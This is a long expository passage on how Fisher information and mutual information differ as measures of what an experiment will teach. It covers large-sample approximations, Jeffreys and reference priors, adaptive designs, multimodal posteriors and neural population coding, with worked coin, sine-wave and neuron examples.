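Whether a prior is wide or narrow depends on the amount of data. Repeating a design $m$ times multiplies $F$ by $m$, which has the same effect on $\Sigma F$ as multiplying the prior variance by $m$. At a prior variance of 0.01, the design with all its measurements at $x=1$ is better than the even split for four measurements, equal to it at 200, and worse beyond that. With enough data, any prior of fixed width is effectively wide, and the determinant determines the ranking.

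### Narrow priors outside the linear model

The narrow-prior limit holds well beyond straight lines. Kujala (2016), in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*, proved a version for smooth models in general:

$$I(\theta;y)\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma\,F(\bar\theta)\big),$$

where $\bar\theta$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of whatever the investigator believes just before the observation. The error is at most a constant times the average cubed distance of $\theta$ from $\bar\theta$. The parameter must lie in a bounded convex region, and the first and second derivatives of the log-likelihood must have a common bound.

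Mutual information is the entropy of the prediction minus the average entropy when $\theta$ is known. When both entropies are expanded around the prediction at $\bar\theta$, the constant and first-order terms cancel, leaving half the variance of the ratio $p(y\mid\theta)/p(y\mid\bar\theta)$ across plausible values of $\theta$, averaged over outcomes. For $\theta$ close to $\bar\theta$, this ratio is about one plus the score times $\theta-\bar\theta$. Its variance is therefore the squared score times the prior variance, and the average squared score is Fisher information.

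The coin shows how narrow the prior has to be. At $\bar\theta=0.5$ the Fisher information of a toss is 4, so the approximation is twice the prior variance. It gives 0.0238 nats for the Beta(10,10) prior, where the exact value is 0.0244, and 0.100 nats for Beta(2,2), where the exact value is 0.110. Even for the flat prior, which is wide, it gives 0.167 nats, compared with an exact value of 0.193. Averaging the Fisher information over the flat prior gave infinity, so evaluating it at the mean is an improvement here.

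### Many observations of the same kind

Now let the investigator make $n$ independent observations, all from the same smooth model with $d$ parameters. As $n$ grows,

$$I(\theta;y_1,\dots,y_n)\approx H(\theta)+\frac d2\log\frac n{2\pi e}+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\log\det F(\theta),$$

where $F(\theta)$ is the Fisher information of one observation and the error shrinks to zero.

The proof goes through the shape of the posterior. The log-likelihood is a sum of $n$ terms, so its curvature grows in proportion to $n$ while the log-prior stays as it was. Close to its peak, the log-posterior then looks like a downward parabola, and a distribution with a parabolic log-density is normal. (Statisticians know this result as the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.) Its precision is the observed information, which settles near $nF(\theta)$ at the true $\theta$. A normal distribution with that precision has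 entropy

$$\frac d2\log\frac{2\pi e}n-\frac12\log\det F(\theta).$$

Average this over the prior, subtract it from $H(\theta)$, and the formula follows.

The weak point of the sketch is the step from "the posterior is nearly normal" to "its entropy is nearly that of a normal", because a little probability far from the peak hardly changes the shape but can change the entropy. Clarke (1989), in *Asymptotic cumulative risk and Bayes risk under entropy loss, with applications*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Andrew Barron, justified this step with upper and lower bounds. The proof used Laplace's method, which approximates an integral from the integrand's behaviour near its peak, and the fact that no distribution with a given variance has more entropy than the normal.

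Bernardo's 1979 paper linked the long-run behaviour of mutual information to the choice of a prior, but Berger and colleagues describe its original formulation as largely informal. Clarke and Barron supplied rigorous versions in 1990 and 1994. Clarke and Ghosal (2010), in *Reference priors for exponential families with increasing dimension*, note that Ibragimov and Hasminsky had already reached Bernardo's main conclusion in 1973, also by way of posterior normality.

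The formula requires independent observations and a fixed number of parameters, and different parameter values must give different distributions of data. The log-likelihood must be twice continuously differentiable, with derivatives that don't vary too much on average, and the Fisher information matrix must be invertible. The prior needs a continuous density, and the standard proofs also assume it is confined to a bounded region away from the edges of the parameter space. Models that break these conditions can behave quite differently.

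Clarke and Ghosal asked how fast the number of parameters can grow with the number of observations, $n$, instead of staying fixed. Their proofs allow it to grow almost as fast as the cube root of $n$ for independent normal means, but only almost as fast as the ninth root for multinomial data (counts in several categories). For a million observations, the cube root is 100 and the ninth root is less than 5. They don't know whether these rates are the best possible.

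For the coin under a flat prior, the prior entropy is 0 and the average of $\log F$ is 2. The formula therefore becomes $1+\tfrac12\log(n/2\pi e)$, and an exact calculation is also possible:

| Tosses | Exact mutual information (nats) | Large-sample formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | −0.419 |
| 10 | 0.854 | 0.732 |
| 100 | 1.900 | 1.884 |

For a single toss the formula gives a negative number, which is impossible. By a hundred tosses it is within 1%.

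The first two terms of the formula are the same for every design with the same $n$, so mutual information ranks such designs by the prior average of $\log\det F(\theta)$. The width of the prior affects this ranking only by determining which values of $\theta$ the average covers. If one design has the larger determinant at every plausible $\theta$, it has the higher mutual information in large samples under every prior on those values. If each design has the larger determinant at some plausible values, investigators with different priors can rank the designs differently, and so can an investigator who evaluates the determinant at one best guess.

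The unreliable friend, who misreports one toss in four, illustrates the size of such a difference. Under the flat prior, half the average of the log ratio of the two Fisher informations is 0.955 nats. After any large number of tosses, someone who sees the coin directly therefore gains about that much more information than someone relying on the friend. The person relying on the friend needs 6.75 times as many tosses to gain the same information. This factor is larger than 4, the ratio of Fisher informations for a fair coin, because the ratio is higher for biased coins and the average includes them.

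### The Jeffreys prior

The large-sample formula also answers a different question: under which prior would the data teach the most? Both terms that depend on the prior are averages over it, and they combine neatly. Let $c$ be the integral of $\sqrt{\det F(\theta)}$ over the parameter space, assume it is finite, and define a density

$$J(\theta)=\frac{\sqrt{\det F(\theta)}}c.$$

Then

$$H(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\log\det F(\theta)=\log c-D(p\,\|\,J).$$

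The divergence is smallest when $p=J$, so $J$ is the prior that maximises mutual information in large samples. Harold Jeffreys had proposed this density decades earlier because two people who parameterise the same model differently and apply his rule arrive at the same prior beliefs. In smooth models with one parameter, the Jeffreys prior is also the reference prior that Berger and colleagues construct.

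The Jeffreys prior gives about the same weight to each value of $\theta$ that the data can distinguish. After $n$ observations, these values lie roughly $1/\sqrt{nF(\theta)}$ apart, so they are closer together where the Fisher information $F$ is high, and the prior puts more weight there. For the coin, $c=\pi$. An investigator with a flat prior can expect to learn less than one with the Jeffreys prior, and the difference approaches $\log\pi-1\approx0.145$ nats as the number of tosses grows.

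This result applies to continuous priors as the number of observations grows, not to the separate-point priors that do best for a fixed number of observations. Van Biesbroeck (2023), in *Generalized Mutual Information and Their Reference Priors Under Csizar f-Divergence*, replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the definition of mutual information with other measures of how far two distributions differ. The Jeffreys prior was still the best, so the result doesn't depend on the logarithm.

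For models with several parameters, Clarke and Barron established conditions under which maximising mutual information about all the parameters jointly gives the Jeffreys prior. Berger and colleagues follow a tradition that instead treats the parameters in sequence, because joint maximisation can lead to marginalisation paradoxes, in which two apparently valid ways of deriving one parameter's posterior from the same data give different results. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation $\sigma$, the joint method gives a prior proportional to $1/\sigma^2$ and the sequential method gives one proportional to $1/\sigma$.

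Berger and colleagues also give a method for finding the reference prior that does not require posterior normality. It starts with almost any convenient prior and considers the posterior after many repetitions of the experiment with $\theta$ as the true value. It averages the logarithm of the posterior density at $\theta$ over the possible data, then exponentiates the average. Up to a constant factor, the result approaches the reference prior as the number of repetitions increases. In a smooth model, the posterior is nearly normal and its density at the true value is typically proportional to $\sqrt{\det F(\theta)}$, so the method gives the Jeffreys prior.

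### Choosing one observation at a time

Many experiments let the investigator choose each measurement after seeing the results of the earlier ones. A natural rule is to pick the measurement with the highest mutual information under the current posterior. Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, proved that under this rule the posterior after $N$ observations is nearly normal with covariance $(B^*)^{-1}/N$. Here $B^*$ is the weighted average of the available measurements' Fisher information matrices, evaluated at the true parameter value, that has the largest determinant. The investigator therefore ends up with the D-optimal design for the true parameters without knowing them at the start.

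The usual alternative is to draw the measurements at random from a fixed distribution. The posterior covariance then involves the average Fisher information matrix under that distribution, and the determinant of this matrix can't exceed that of $B^*$. Measured by this determinant, the adaptive rule is never less efficient in the long run.

Paninski simulated a neuron whose firing probability is highest when a stimulus $x$ equals its preferred value $\theta$ and falls with distance from it. The prior on $\theta$ was flat between 0 and 1, and the true value was 0.2. After 100 trials, the curve of mutual information against $x$ closely resembled that of Fisher information. Both peaked at the same stimuli, on the flanks of the firing curve. At the preferred stimulus, the firing probability is at its maximum, so a small change in $\theta$ barely affects it, and repeatedly presenting that stimulus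 would give the least information about $\theta$.

The theorem depends on smoothness and on a bounded set of possible parameters, and Paninski gives two examples where the rule fails without them. In one, a response probability jumps at two unknown thresholds, and the left jump is easier to detect than the right. The best question about the left threshold is always more informative than any about the right, so the investigator never asks about the right one. In the other, the investigator has infinitely many unknown numbers to measure. A number not yet measured is always more informative than one already measured, so the investigator never measures any of them often enough to determine its value. Random sampling would eventually succeed in both cases, and Paninski suggests that adding an occasional random trial would probably fix the adaptive rule.

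Kujala considered Paninski's proofs "not complete" and gave new ones with a stronger conclusion, that the one-step-ahead rule is asymptotically as good as any other way of choosing measurements, including strategies that plan many steps ahead. Under this rule, the observed information per trial converges to $B^*$ for almost every true parameter value, and no other strategy can exceed the determinant of $B^*$ in the long run.

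It may seem odd that a short-sighted rule does so well, particularly since the posterior becomes narrow and a narrow prior favours a trace over a determinant. The two fit together because the trace has changing weights. After $t$ observations with average information matrix $B$, the posterior covariance is about $B^{-1}/t$, so the mutual information of a further measurement $x$ is about

$$\frac1{2t}\operatorname{tr}\big(B^{-1}F_x\big),$$

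where $F_x$ is that measurement's Fisher information matrix. This trace is also the rate at which $\log\det B$ grows when one mixes in a little of $F_x$. Choosing the largest trace at each step therefore means climbing the log-determinant by its steepest available path, and since the log-determinant has a single peak, the climb can't end on a lower hill.

For the straight line with a prior variance of 0.01 on both intercept and slope, the one-step-ahead rule puts the first 100 measurements at $x=1$. By then the sum $a+b$ is known well enough that $x=0$ is equally informative, and the rule then alternates between the two points. After 200 measurements, 150 are at $x=1$ and 50 at $x=0$. After 10,000, the
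counts are 5,050 and 4,950, close to the D-optimal even split.

Kujala's optimality result concerns only the posterior near the true value. The posterior can keep small secondary peaks elsewhere, and under the rule their weight may shrink only about as fast as $1/t$. Because the variance of the main peak also shrinks as $1/t$, a distant minor peak can add a comparable amount to the total variance. An investigator who cares about squared error should therefore use slightly more trials to rule out these peaks than the rule prescribes.

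The benefit of adaptation depends on the problem. In Kujala's example, an observer either detects a stimulus or doesn't, and the unknown is a detection threshold between 0 and 100. The detection probability rises from low to high over a few units around the threshold. A trial at the threshold has Fisher information ¼, while trials spread evenly over the range average at most 0.01. A fixed, evenly spread design therefore needs at least 25 times as many trials for the same accuracy, and doubling the range roughly doubles that factor.

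Kujala's theorem also covers measurements that use different amounts of a resource such as time. The rule is then to maximize mutual information divided by the expected amount used. If a trial takes four times as long when the observer misses the stimulus as when they detect it, the best stimulus is one they detect two times in three. Compared with a stimulus detected half the time, it carries slightly less Fisher information per trial but saves 10% of the total time.

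An investigator who must fix all the measurements in advance cannot adapt them to the true parameter value as data arrive. For this case Paninski conjectured that the best proportions of each measurement maximise the prior average of the log-determinant of the mixed Fisher information matrix, the same quantity that ranks designs in the large-sample formula. He added that the proof is not difficult if there are finitely many measurements to choose from.

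### What the next observation is worth

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, derived the value of one more observation for classification, where a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ to the possible labels of a case. After $n$ training examples, the mutual information between the parameters and the label of a new case is

$$\frac1{2n}\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k},$$

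plus an error that shrinks faster than $1/n$. Here $\sigma_k^2/n$ is the large-sample variance of the estimated probability of label $k$, which one obtains from the inverse Fisher information matrix. The derivation assumes that the model is correct and that the posterior becomes normal. Although Jain and Bates arrived at the formula by a different route, it agrees with the trace expression in Kujala's theorem, since the Fisher information matrix of a label is the sum over $k$ of the squared gradients of $p_k$, each divided by $p_k$. They credit the case of two labels to David MacKay in 1992.

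Dividing by $p_k$ means that, for a given uncertainty about a predicted probability, there is more to learn when the true probability is near 0 or 1 than when it is near one half. When the outcome is nearly certain but the model's prediction is uncertain, data can remove most of the model's uncertainty.

Jain and Bates used the formula to study deep ensembles, sets of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Engineers treat disagreement among the networks as a sign of what they could learn from more data. Jain and Bates prove that another method gives the right answer in large samples. This method refits the model many times with random weights on the training examples and computes the disagreement among the refitted models. In experiments with neural networks, randomness in training contributed more to this disagreement than the reweighting did, which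 helps explain why ensembles work. The proof does not apply directly to neural networks. Swapping two hidden units leaves a network's predictions unchanged, so different parameter values can fit the data equally well, and the usual conditions for a normal posterior fail.

For a coin, the formula simplifies to $1/(2n)$, whatever the bias. After 99 heads and 99 tails, this is 0.0025 nats, close to the exact value. In any smooth model with $d$ parameters, if the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the average is $d/(2n)$, which is also how much $\tfrac d2\log n$ grows with each new observation.

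Fisher information cancels out of this last expression. After a thousand tosses, the next toss gives a direct observer about 0.0005 nats, and the friend's next report gives the same amount to someone who has heard a thousand reports. The report is noisier, but the person who relies on it has more left to learn. If that person could now choose between hearing another report and seeing a toss directly, and the coin was close to fair, seeing the toss would give about four times as much information, matching the ratio of the Fisher informations.

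## When does Fisher information misjudge how much will be learned?

If two distant parameter values predict the same data, an observation can't tell them apart, but the Fisher information at each is the same as if the other did not exist.

Suppose someone wakes with no idea of the time and glimpses only one hand of a clock. The minute hand turns twelve times as fast as the hour hand, so the same error in reading its angle causes only a twelfth of the error in the time, and its Fisher information about the time is 144 times as high. But the minute hand doesn't show which of the twelve hours it is. This offsets its greater precision, so the mutual information is the same for both hands.

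### A sine wave with more and more cycles

The same thing happens in a model with a simple formula. Let $\theta$ be an unknown angle with a flat prior on the whole circle, and let

$$y=\sin(k\theta)+\text{noise},$$

where $k$ is a whole number and the noise is normal with variance $s$. The slope of the sine wave is $k\cos(k\theta)$, so

$$F(\theta)=\frac{k^2\cos^2(k\theta)}s,\qquad \mathbb{E}_\theta F(\theta)=\frac{k^2}{2s},$$

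because a squared cosine averages one half over complete cycles. The average Fisher information therefore grows without limit as $k$ increases.

Mutual information is the entropy of the prediction minus the entropy of the noise, and neither depends on $k$. When $\theta$ goes once round the circle, $k\theta$ goes round $k$ times at a steady speed, so $k\theta$ is also equally likely to be any angle. The distribution of $\sin(k\theta)$ is then the same for every $k$, and so is the mutual information. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1:

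| $k$ | Average Fisher information | Large-sample formula (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Typical number of posterior peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2.03 | 1.70 | 2 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 4.33 | 1.70 | 20 |
| 100 | 500,000 | 6.63 | 1.70 | 200 |

Suppose the reading is 0.5. For $k=1$, the posterior has two peaks, at 30° and 150°, each with a standard deviation of about 6.6°. For $k=10$, the posterior has twenty peaks, at 3°, 15°, 39°, 51° and so on round the circle, each with a standard deviation of about 0.66°. There are ten times as many peaks and each is a tenth as wide, so the posterior has the same entropy in both cases.

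The large-sample formula, which estimates mutual information from the average log-determinant of Fisher information, assumes that the posterior has a single peak. Here the posterior has $2k$ peaks, and the formula's error approaches $\log 2k$ as the noise shrinks. Averaging repeated readings has the same effect as reducing the noise, so more data of the same kind will not remove this error.

A fast wave is still better for someone who already knows roughly where $\theta$ is. If the prior is centred on 0° with a standard deviation of 1°, only one of the twenty peaks is plausible. The mutual information is then about 0.69 nats for $k=10$ and 0.015 nats for $k=1$.

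### Weak data, boundaries, jumps and separate values

Several peaks make the large-sample formula too high. Other conditions make it too low, or leave it without a value:

| Condition | Example | Large-sample formula (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few or very noisy data | The steel rod and the coarse ruler | −1.61 | 0.020 |
| Nearby boundaries | A parameter between 0 and 1, noise standard deviation 0.5 | −0.73 | 0.144 |
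| A jump in the likelihood | Learning whether a parameter between 0 and 1 exceeds one half | minus infinity | 0.693 |
| Separate parameter values | A coin that is two-headed with probability 0.05, otherwise fair | does not exist | 0.033 |

For the rod, the formula reduces to $\tfrac12\log(vF)$, whereas the exact answer is $\tfrac12\log(1+vF)$. The missing 1 represents what the carpenter knew beforehand. Leaving it out makes little difference when the data are much more precise than the prior, but it makes a large difference for the rod, where $vF$ is only 0.04.

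Boundaries cause a similar error. A flat prior between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, less than that of the noise, but the formula treats the posterior as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, much of it outside the permitted range. Boundaries can also make Fisher information overstate how much will be learned. If a coin has a one in a thousand chance of landing heads, ten tosses have a Fisher information of about 10,000, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.01. But the ten tosses will nearly always all be tails, and a flat prior then leads to a posterior that peaks at zero and has a standard deviation of 0.077.

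In the third example, Fisher information is zero everywhere except at one half, where the derivative does not exist. Neighbouring parameter values on the same side of one half predict the same answer, so there is no curvature, but the answer still rules out half of the parameter's range.

### Neurons as a test case

Neuroscientists use both measures to study how much the firing of a group of neurons reveals about a stimulus, such as the direction of a moving bar. The stimulus is the unknown parameter, and the data are the number of spikes (electrical pulses) each neuron fires in a short period. A neuron's tuning curve gives its average response to each stimulus. The prior is the distribution of stimuli in the animal's surroundings or in the experiment.

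Brunel and Nadal, in *Mutual information, Fisher information, and population coding* (1998), linked the two measures for large populations of neurons. *Fisher and Shannon Information in Finite Neural Populations* (Yarrow, Challis and Seriès, 2012) sets out the argument in steps, starting with an estimator that turns the spikes into a guess at the stimulus. The guess has normal errors and the smallest variance that the Cramér–Rao bound allows, $1/F(\theta)$, so its entropy given the stimulus is $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e/F(\theta))$. Processing the spikes can't add information, so the spikes carry at least as much information about the stimulus as the guess does. If the guess is very precise, its overall distribution is nearly that of the stimulus, so its overall entropy is close to $H(\theta)$. Subtracting the average entropy of the guess given the stimulus from $H(\theta)$ then gives the large-sample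 formula for one parameter, with $F(\theta)$ now the Fisher information of the whole population.

Many neuroscientists took this formula to be a lower bound on mutual information. Wei and Stocker (2016) showed that it can be an upper bound when the noise is small, and recommended treating it as an approximation. Huang and Zhang (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds and Approximations in Neural Population Coding*, also found that it is not a lower bound in general. The argument for a lower bound holds if one uses the variance that an estimator achieves. Replacing that variance with the Cramér–Rao minimum can only raise the result, possibly above the mutual information. The formula is too high for the sine wave and too low for the rod.

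### How many neurons are enough?

The Fisher-based approximation to mutual information can be very accurate for a one-dimensional stimulus. Huang and Zhang simulated neurons with single-peaked tuning curves and an average of 20 spikes at the peak, then compared the approximation with mutual information estimated by random sampling. The error was below 1% with ten or more neurons and below 0.1% with a hundred or more.

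Yarrow and colleagues were less optimistic. They used random sampling for populations of up to 256 neurons to study which stimuli a given neuron encodes best and how much information the population carries in total. With around a hundred neurons, Fisher information gave accurate estimates of both, even with realistic variability, correlated noise and short observation times. With fewer than about fifty, it could be misleading. The number of neurons is only a rough guide to whether Fisher information will be accurate, because firing rates, noise and observation time also affect how precisely the population determines the stimulus.

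Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, provide the best case for relying on the Fisher-based formula. They maximised it to find how a population should divide its neurons and spikes among stimuli of unequal frequency, and found that the density of neurons should be proportional to the frequency of the stimulus. They then checked the formula against random sampling, using stimulus distributions and cell densities fitted to natural sounds and images and to recordings from cats and monkeys. Each simulated population had as many neurons as were recorded, from 76 to 553. At 0.1, 1 and 10 spikes per neuron, the formula was within 1% of the sampled mutual information, even though the smallest population fires only about eight spikes in total at the lowest rate.

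The conditions suited the approximation, however, because each stimulus had one dimension and neighbouring tuning curves overlapped. Ganguli and Simoncelli also restricted their search to stretched and rescaled versions of one standard population, so it could not find codes with very steep or repeating tuning curves. An unrestricted search for the highest Fisher information is riskier because it favours codes for which the approximation is too high.

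### Short observation times and steep tuning curves

An animal often has to react after only a few spikes. *Optimal Short-Term Population Coding* (Bethge, Rotermund and Pawelzik, 2002) studies the best codes under limits on the number of neurons, the observation time and the firing rates. Fisher information still bounds the mean squared error of unbiased estimates under these limits, but the paper concludes that it is of limited use for describing how precise a code is. The paper uses the smallest achievable mean squared error to settle a question that Fisher information left ambiguous.

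According to a thesis by Bethge, Fisher information is raised most by a small dynamic range, meaning that a neuron's response rises from its minimum to its maximum over a narrow range of stimuli. A hypothetical neuron shows how Fisher information can then mislead. Suppose its stimulus is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The neuron is silent for low stimuli and fires nine spikes on average for high ones. In between, over a width $w$ centred on one half, the square root of the average count rises linearly. If the counts have a Poisson distribution (the usual model for random spikes), Fisher information is $36/w^2$ in the rising part and zero elsewhere, so its average is $36/w$.

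| Width of the rising part | Average Fisher information | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 0.84 |
| Approaching 0 | grows without limit | approaches 0.69 |

A moderately steep curve is better than a gradual one by either measure. But as the curve approaches a step, the neuron signals little more than which half of the range the stimulus is in, which provides at most $\log 2$ nats. Bethge's calculations of mean squared error confirmed an advantage for small dynamic ranges, so Fisher information favoured the right kind of tuning curve there but exaggerated its benefit.

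*Reassessing optimal neural population codes with neurometric functions* (2011) compared codes by how well an ideal observer could distinguish two stimuli or reconstruct one. It reports that the best tuning width and the best pattern of correlations both depend strongly on the observation time. The codes that maximise Fisher information do not change with the observation time, and are severely suboptimal when there are few spikes. For independent Poisson neurons, these codes stay the same because doubling the observation time doubles the Fisher information of every code, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

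### Tuning curves with several peaks

Some neurons respond periodically, like the sine wave. Grid cells, which help an animal keep track of its position, fire when the animal is at any of many regularly spaced places. *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?* (Lenninger, Skoglund and colleagues, 2023) compares periodic tuning curves with the single-peaked curves that are common in early visual areas. In the paper's model, Fisher information is proportional to the average of one over the squared period, so it is $k^2$ times as high if every curve has $k$ peaks across the range instead of one, as in the sine example.

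If all the neurons have tuning curves with the same short period, the stimulus remains ambiguous however long they fire. Combining groups of neurons with different periods can resolve the ambiguity. Each group's likelihood has several peaks, and the true stimulus is where peaks from all the groups line up. But with few spikes, small shifts in the peaks can make them line up better at a wrong value. The estimate is then off by a large part of the stimulus range, which Lenninger and colleagues call a catastrophic error. Fisher information reflects only the small errors around the correct peak.

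In a simulation of 600 neurons responding to a two-dimensional stimulus, the single-peaked population had the lower mean squared error for roughly the first 30 milliseconds, even though it had the lower Fisher information. After that, the periodic population had the lower error on average, but it still occasionally made errors that spanned much of the stimulus range.

Lenninger and colleagues also measured how long each population needed before its mean squared error fell below twice the Cramér–Rao bound. Populations with higher Fisher information generally needed longer. Background firing of just two spikes per second lengthened this time, especially for populations with short periods. With this background and a two-dimensional stimulus, only the single-peaked population and one whose periods were nearly equal to the full range eliminated catastrophic errors within 40 milliseconds. These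 results concern estimation error rather than mutual information, but as with the sine wave, the cause is peaks far from the true value.

### Images with hundreds of dimensions

The errors can be far larger when the stimulus has many dimensions. Huang and Zhang took patches of up to 900 pixels from photographs of natural scenes and simulated between 10,000 and 100,000 neurons that responded linearly with normal noise. Because they also modelled the patches as normally distributed, they could calculate the mutual information exactly. The error of the Fisher-based formula was always at least 80%, and it exceeded 5,000% for 900-pixel patches and 10,000 neurons.

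The eigenvalues of the linear model explain how this can happen with so many neurons. A direction with a ratio $\lambda$ of prior variance to noise variance contributes $\tfrac12\log(1+\lambda)$ to mutual information, but $\tfrac12\log\lambda$ to the Fisher-based formula. If $\lambda$ is 0.0001, the first is 0.00005 nats and the second is −4.6 nats. Natural images vary a lot in their broad patterns of light and dark and very little in their finest detail, so many directions have a small $\lambda$, and their negative terms outweigh the rest. If all the neurons respond to the same combination of pixels, the Fisher information matrix has determinant zero and the formula gives minus infinity, even though the neurons carry some information.

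Huang and Zhang's correction is to replace $F(\theta)$ in the formula by

$$F(\theta)+P(\theta),\qquad P(\theta)=-\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta^2}\log p(\theta),$$

where $P(\theta)$ is the curvature of the log-prior, a matrix when there are several parameters. For a normal prior this is simply the prior precision, and in the linear model with normal noise the corrected formula is exact, including for the image patches. More generally, they prove that its error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of neurons, under conditions on the smoothness of the model and on how little posterior probability lies far from the true stimulus. Where the prior has two humps, its log-curvature can have the wrong sign between them and spoil the calculation. They then recommend using the prior average of the squared slope of the log-prior, which is the term $P$ in Efroimovich's inequality.

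The correction fixes errors that come from ignoring the prior's precision. It does not help with the sine wave, because a flat prior on a circle has no curvature, so $P(\theta)$ is zero.

### Stimuli that come in separate kinds

Faces and spoken words are separate items, with no continuous scale on which to take a derivative. Kang and Sompolinsky (2001), in *Mutual Information of Population Codes and Distance Measures in Probability Space*, worked out what happens in this case as the number of independent neurons, $N$, grows. For a continuous stimulus, mutual information grows with $\log N$ and has no ceiling. For separate stimuli it approaches the prior entropy, and the remaining gap shrinks exponentially. The rate depends on the pair of stimuli that is hardest to tell apart, through a quantity called the Chernoff distance:

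$$C(p,q)=\max_{0<\alpha<1}\left[-\log\sum_y p(y)^\alpha q(y)^{1-\alpha}\right].$$

Suppose a coin lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time. The Chernoff distance for one toss is 0.144, so after many tosses, each further toss removes a little over 13% of the remaining uncertainty. For two parameter values a tiny distance $\delta$ apart, the Chernoff distance is about $F\delta^2/8$, so Fisher information gives the right rate only when the two values are nearly identical.

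The Chernoff distance is often hard to calculate. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Approximations of Shannon Mutual Information for Discrete Variables with Applications to Neural Population Coding*, proposed an approximation that uses only Kullback–Leibler divergences:

$$I\approx-\mathbb{E}_\theta\log\mathbb{E}_{\theta'}\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_{\theta,\theta'}}e\right).$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are independent draws from the prior, $D_{\theta,\theta'}$ is the divergence between the data distributions they imply, and $e$ is about 2.718. One test used 21 equally likely stimuli and neurons with step-shaped tuning curves, for which Fisher information is useless. The approximation almost exactly matched the sampled mutual information, which levelled off at its ceiling of 3.04 nats, or 4.39 bits.

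The formula also works for continuous parameters, and it takes distant values into account because it compares every parameter value with every other. For the sine wave, it gives the same result for every $k$, since the divergences depend only on the difference between $\sin(k\theta)$ and $\sin(k\theta')$.

### Which prior leaves the most to learn from limited data?

The Jeffreys prior maximises mutual information when the data are unlimited, but with finite data the prior that maximises it usually puts all its weight on separate points. In *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, Mattingly and colleagues found five such points for a normal measurement of a parameter between 0 and 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The Jeffreys prior for the same measurement is uniform over that range.

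The best prior is discrete because of a condition that it has to satisfy. Mutual information is a prior average of divergences from the overall prediction, so if some value of $\theta$ had a divergence above this average, moving a little prior weight there would raise it. At the best prior, therefore, the divergence equals the mutual information wherever there is weight and is no higher anywhere else. With finite data the divergence is a very smooth function of $\theta$, and it generally reaches its maximum at only a finite number of points. (The exception is a model with an exact continuous symmetry, such as a position on a circle measured with the same noise everywhere. The best prior is then flat.)

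Let $L$ be the length of the parameter range in units of the noise standard deviation or, more generally, the integral of $\sqrt F$ over the range. As the data improve, the number of points in the prior that maximizes mutual information grows roughly as $L^{4/3}$. This is faster than the number of values that the data can distinguish, so the prior eventually approaches the Jeffreys prior.

The difference matters most in models with many parameters, some of which barely affect the data. Fisher information can be positive in a direction even if the whole range of values in that direction is too short for the experiment to resolve. The Jeffreys prior still includes this range in the volume. Mattingly and colleagues describe a cone-shaped parameter space whose length is 50 noise standard deviations and whose cross-section has $n$ further dimensions, all too small to measure. Along the length,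 scaled to run from 0 to 1, the Jeffreys prior has density $(n+1)x^n$. With ten such dimensions, half of its weight lies in the last 6% of the length, for reasons that no data from the experiment could confirm or refute.

Another example is a radioactive source containing equal amounts of two isotopes with unknown decay rates, measured at two times. When the noise is large, the best prior allows only two possibilities, that both isotopes decay immediately or that neither decays. As the noise falls, new points appear first along the line where the two rates are equal, which amounts to a simpler, one-parameter model, and later at pairs of different, finite rates. Going from one useful parameter to two took about fifty times as much data. The Jeffreys prior does not change with the amount of data, because repeating an experiment multiplies its Fisher information by a constant that cancels when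 the prior is normalized.

A prior on separate points almost certainly excludes the true value. Mattingly and colleagues accept this because they want a model that keeps only the details the experiment can detect. The prior also depends on how much data the investigator plans to collect, which is harder to accept. Adding a second run can change the prior, and therefore the posterior, in a way that Bayes' rule does not describe. The method is therefore better suited to choosing a simplified model than to expressing what someone believes about the parameters.

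## How does each measure value several observations taken together?

Investigators often commit to a batch of observations before seeing any results. If the observations are independent given the parameters, the Fisher information of the batch is the sum of the separate Fisher informations. Under the same condition, the mutual information of the batch is at most the sum of the separate values, and usually less, because the observations provide some of the same information about the parameters.

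### Why repeats add less and less

Independence "once the parameters are known" is called conditional independence. Two readings of a plank with separate errors have this property: the first reading helps to predict the second for someone who doesn't know the plank's length, but not for someone who does. The probability of both results is then a product, so the log-likelihood is a sum, and so is its curvature:

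$$F_{1,2}(\theta)=F_1(\theta)+F_2(\theta).$$

Mutual information follows a chain rule instead:

$$I(\theta;y_1,y_2)=I(\theta;y_1)+I(\theta;y_2\mid y_1).$$

The last term is the average information that $y_2$ adds once $y_1$ is known. It equals $H(y_2\mid y_1)-H(y_2\mid\theta)$, whereas $y_2$ alone would give $H(y_2)-H(y_2\mid\theta)$. Seeing $y_1$ can't make $y_2$ harder to predict on average, so $y_2$ adds at most what it would have given alone. The difference is $I(y_1;y_2)$, the mutual information between the two observations.

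For $n$ measurements of one unknown, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the Fisher information is $n$ and the mutual information is $\tfrac12\log(1+n)$.

| Measurements | Fisher information | Half its logarithm | Mutual information (nats) | Added by the last measurement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.347 | 0.549 | 0.203 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.549 | 0.693 | 0.144 |
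| 10 | 10 | 1.151 | 1.199 | 0.048 |

The prior here is as precise as one reading, so the first reading doubles the precision, the second raises it by a half, and the third by a third. Because the readings overlap in what they teach, all three together give only twice as much mutual information as the first alone.

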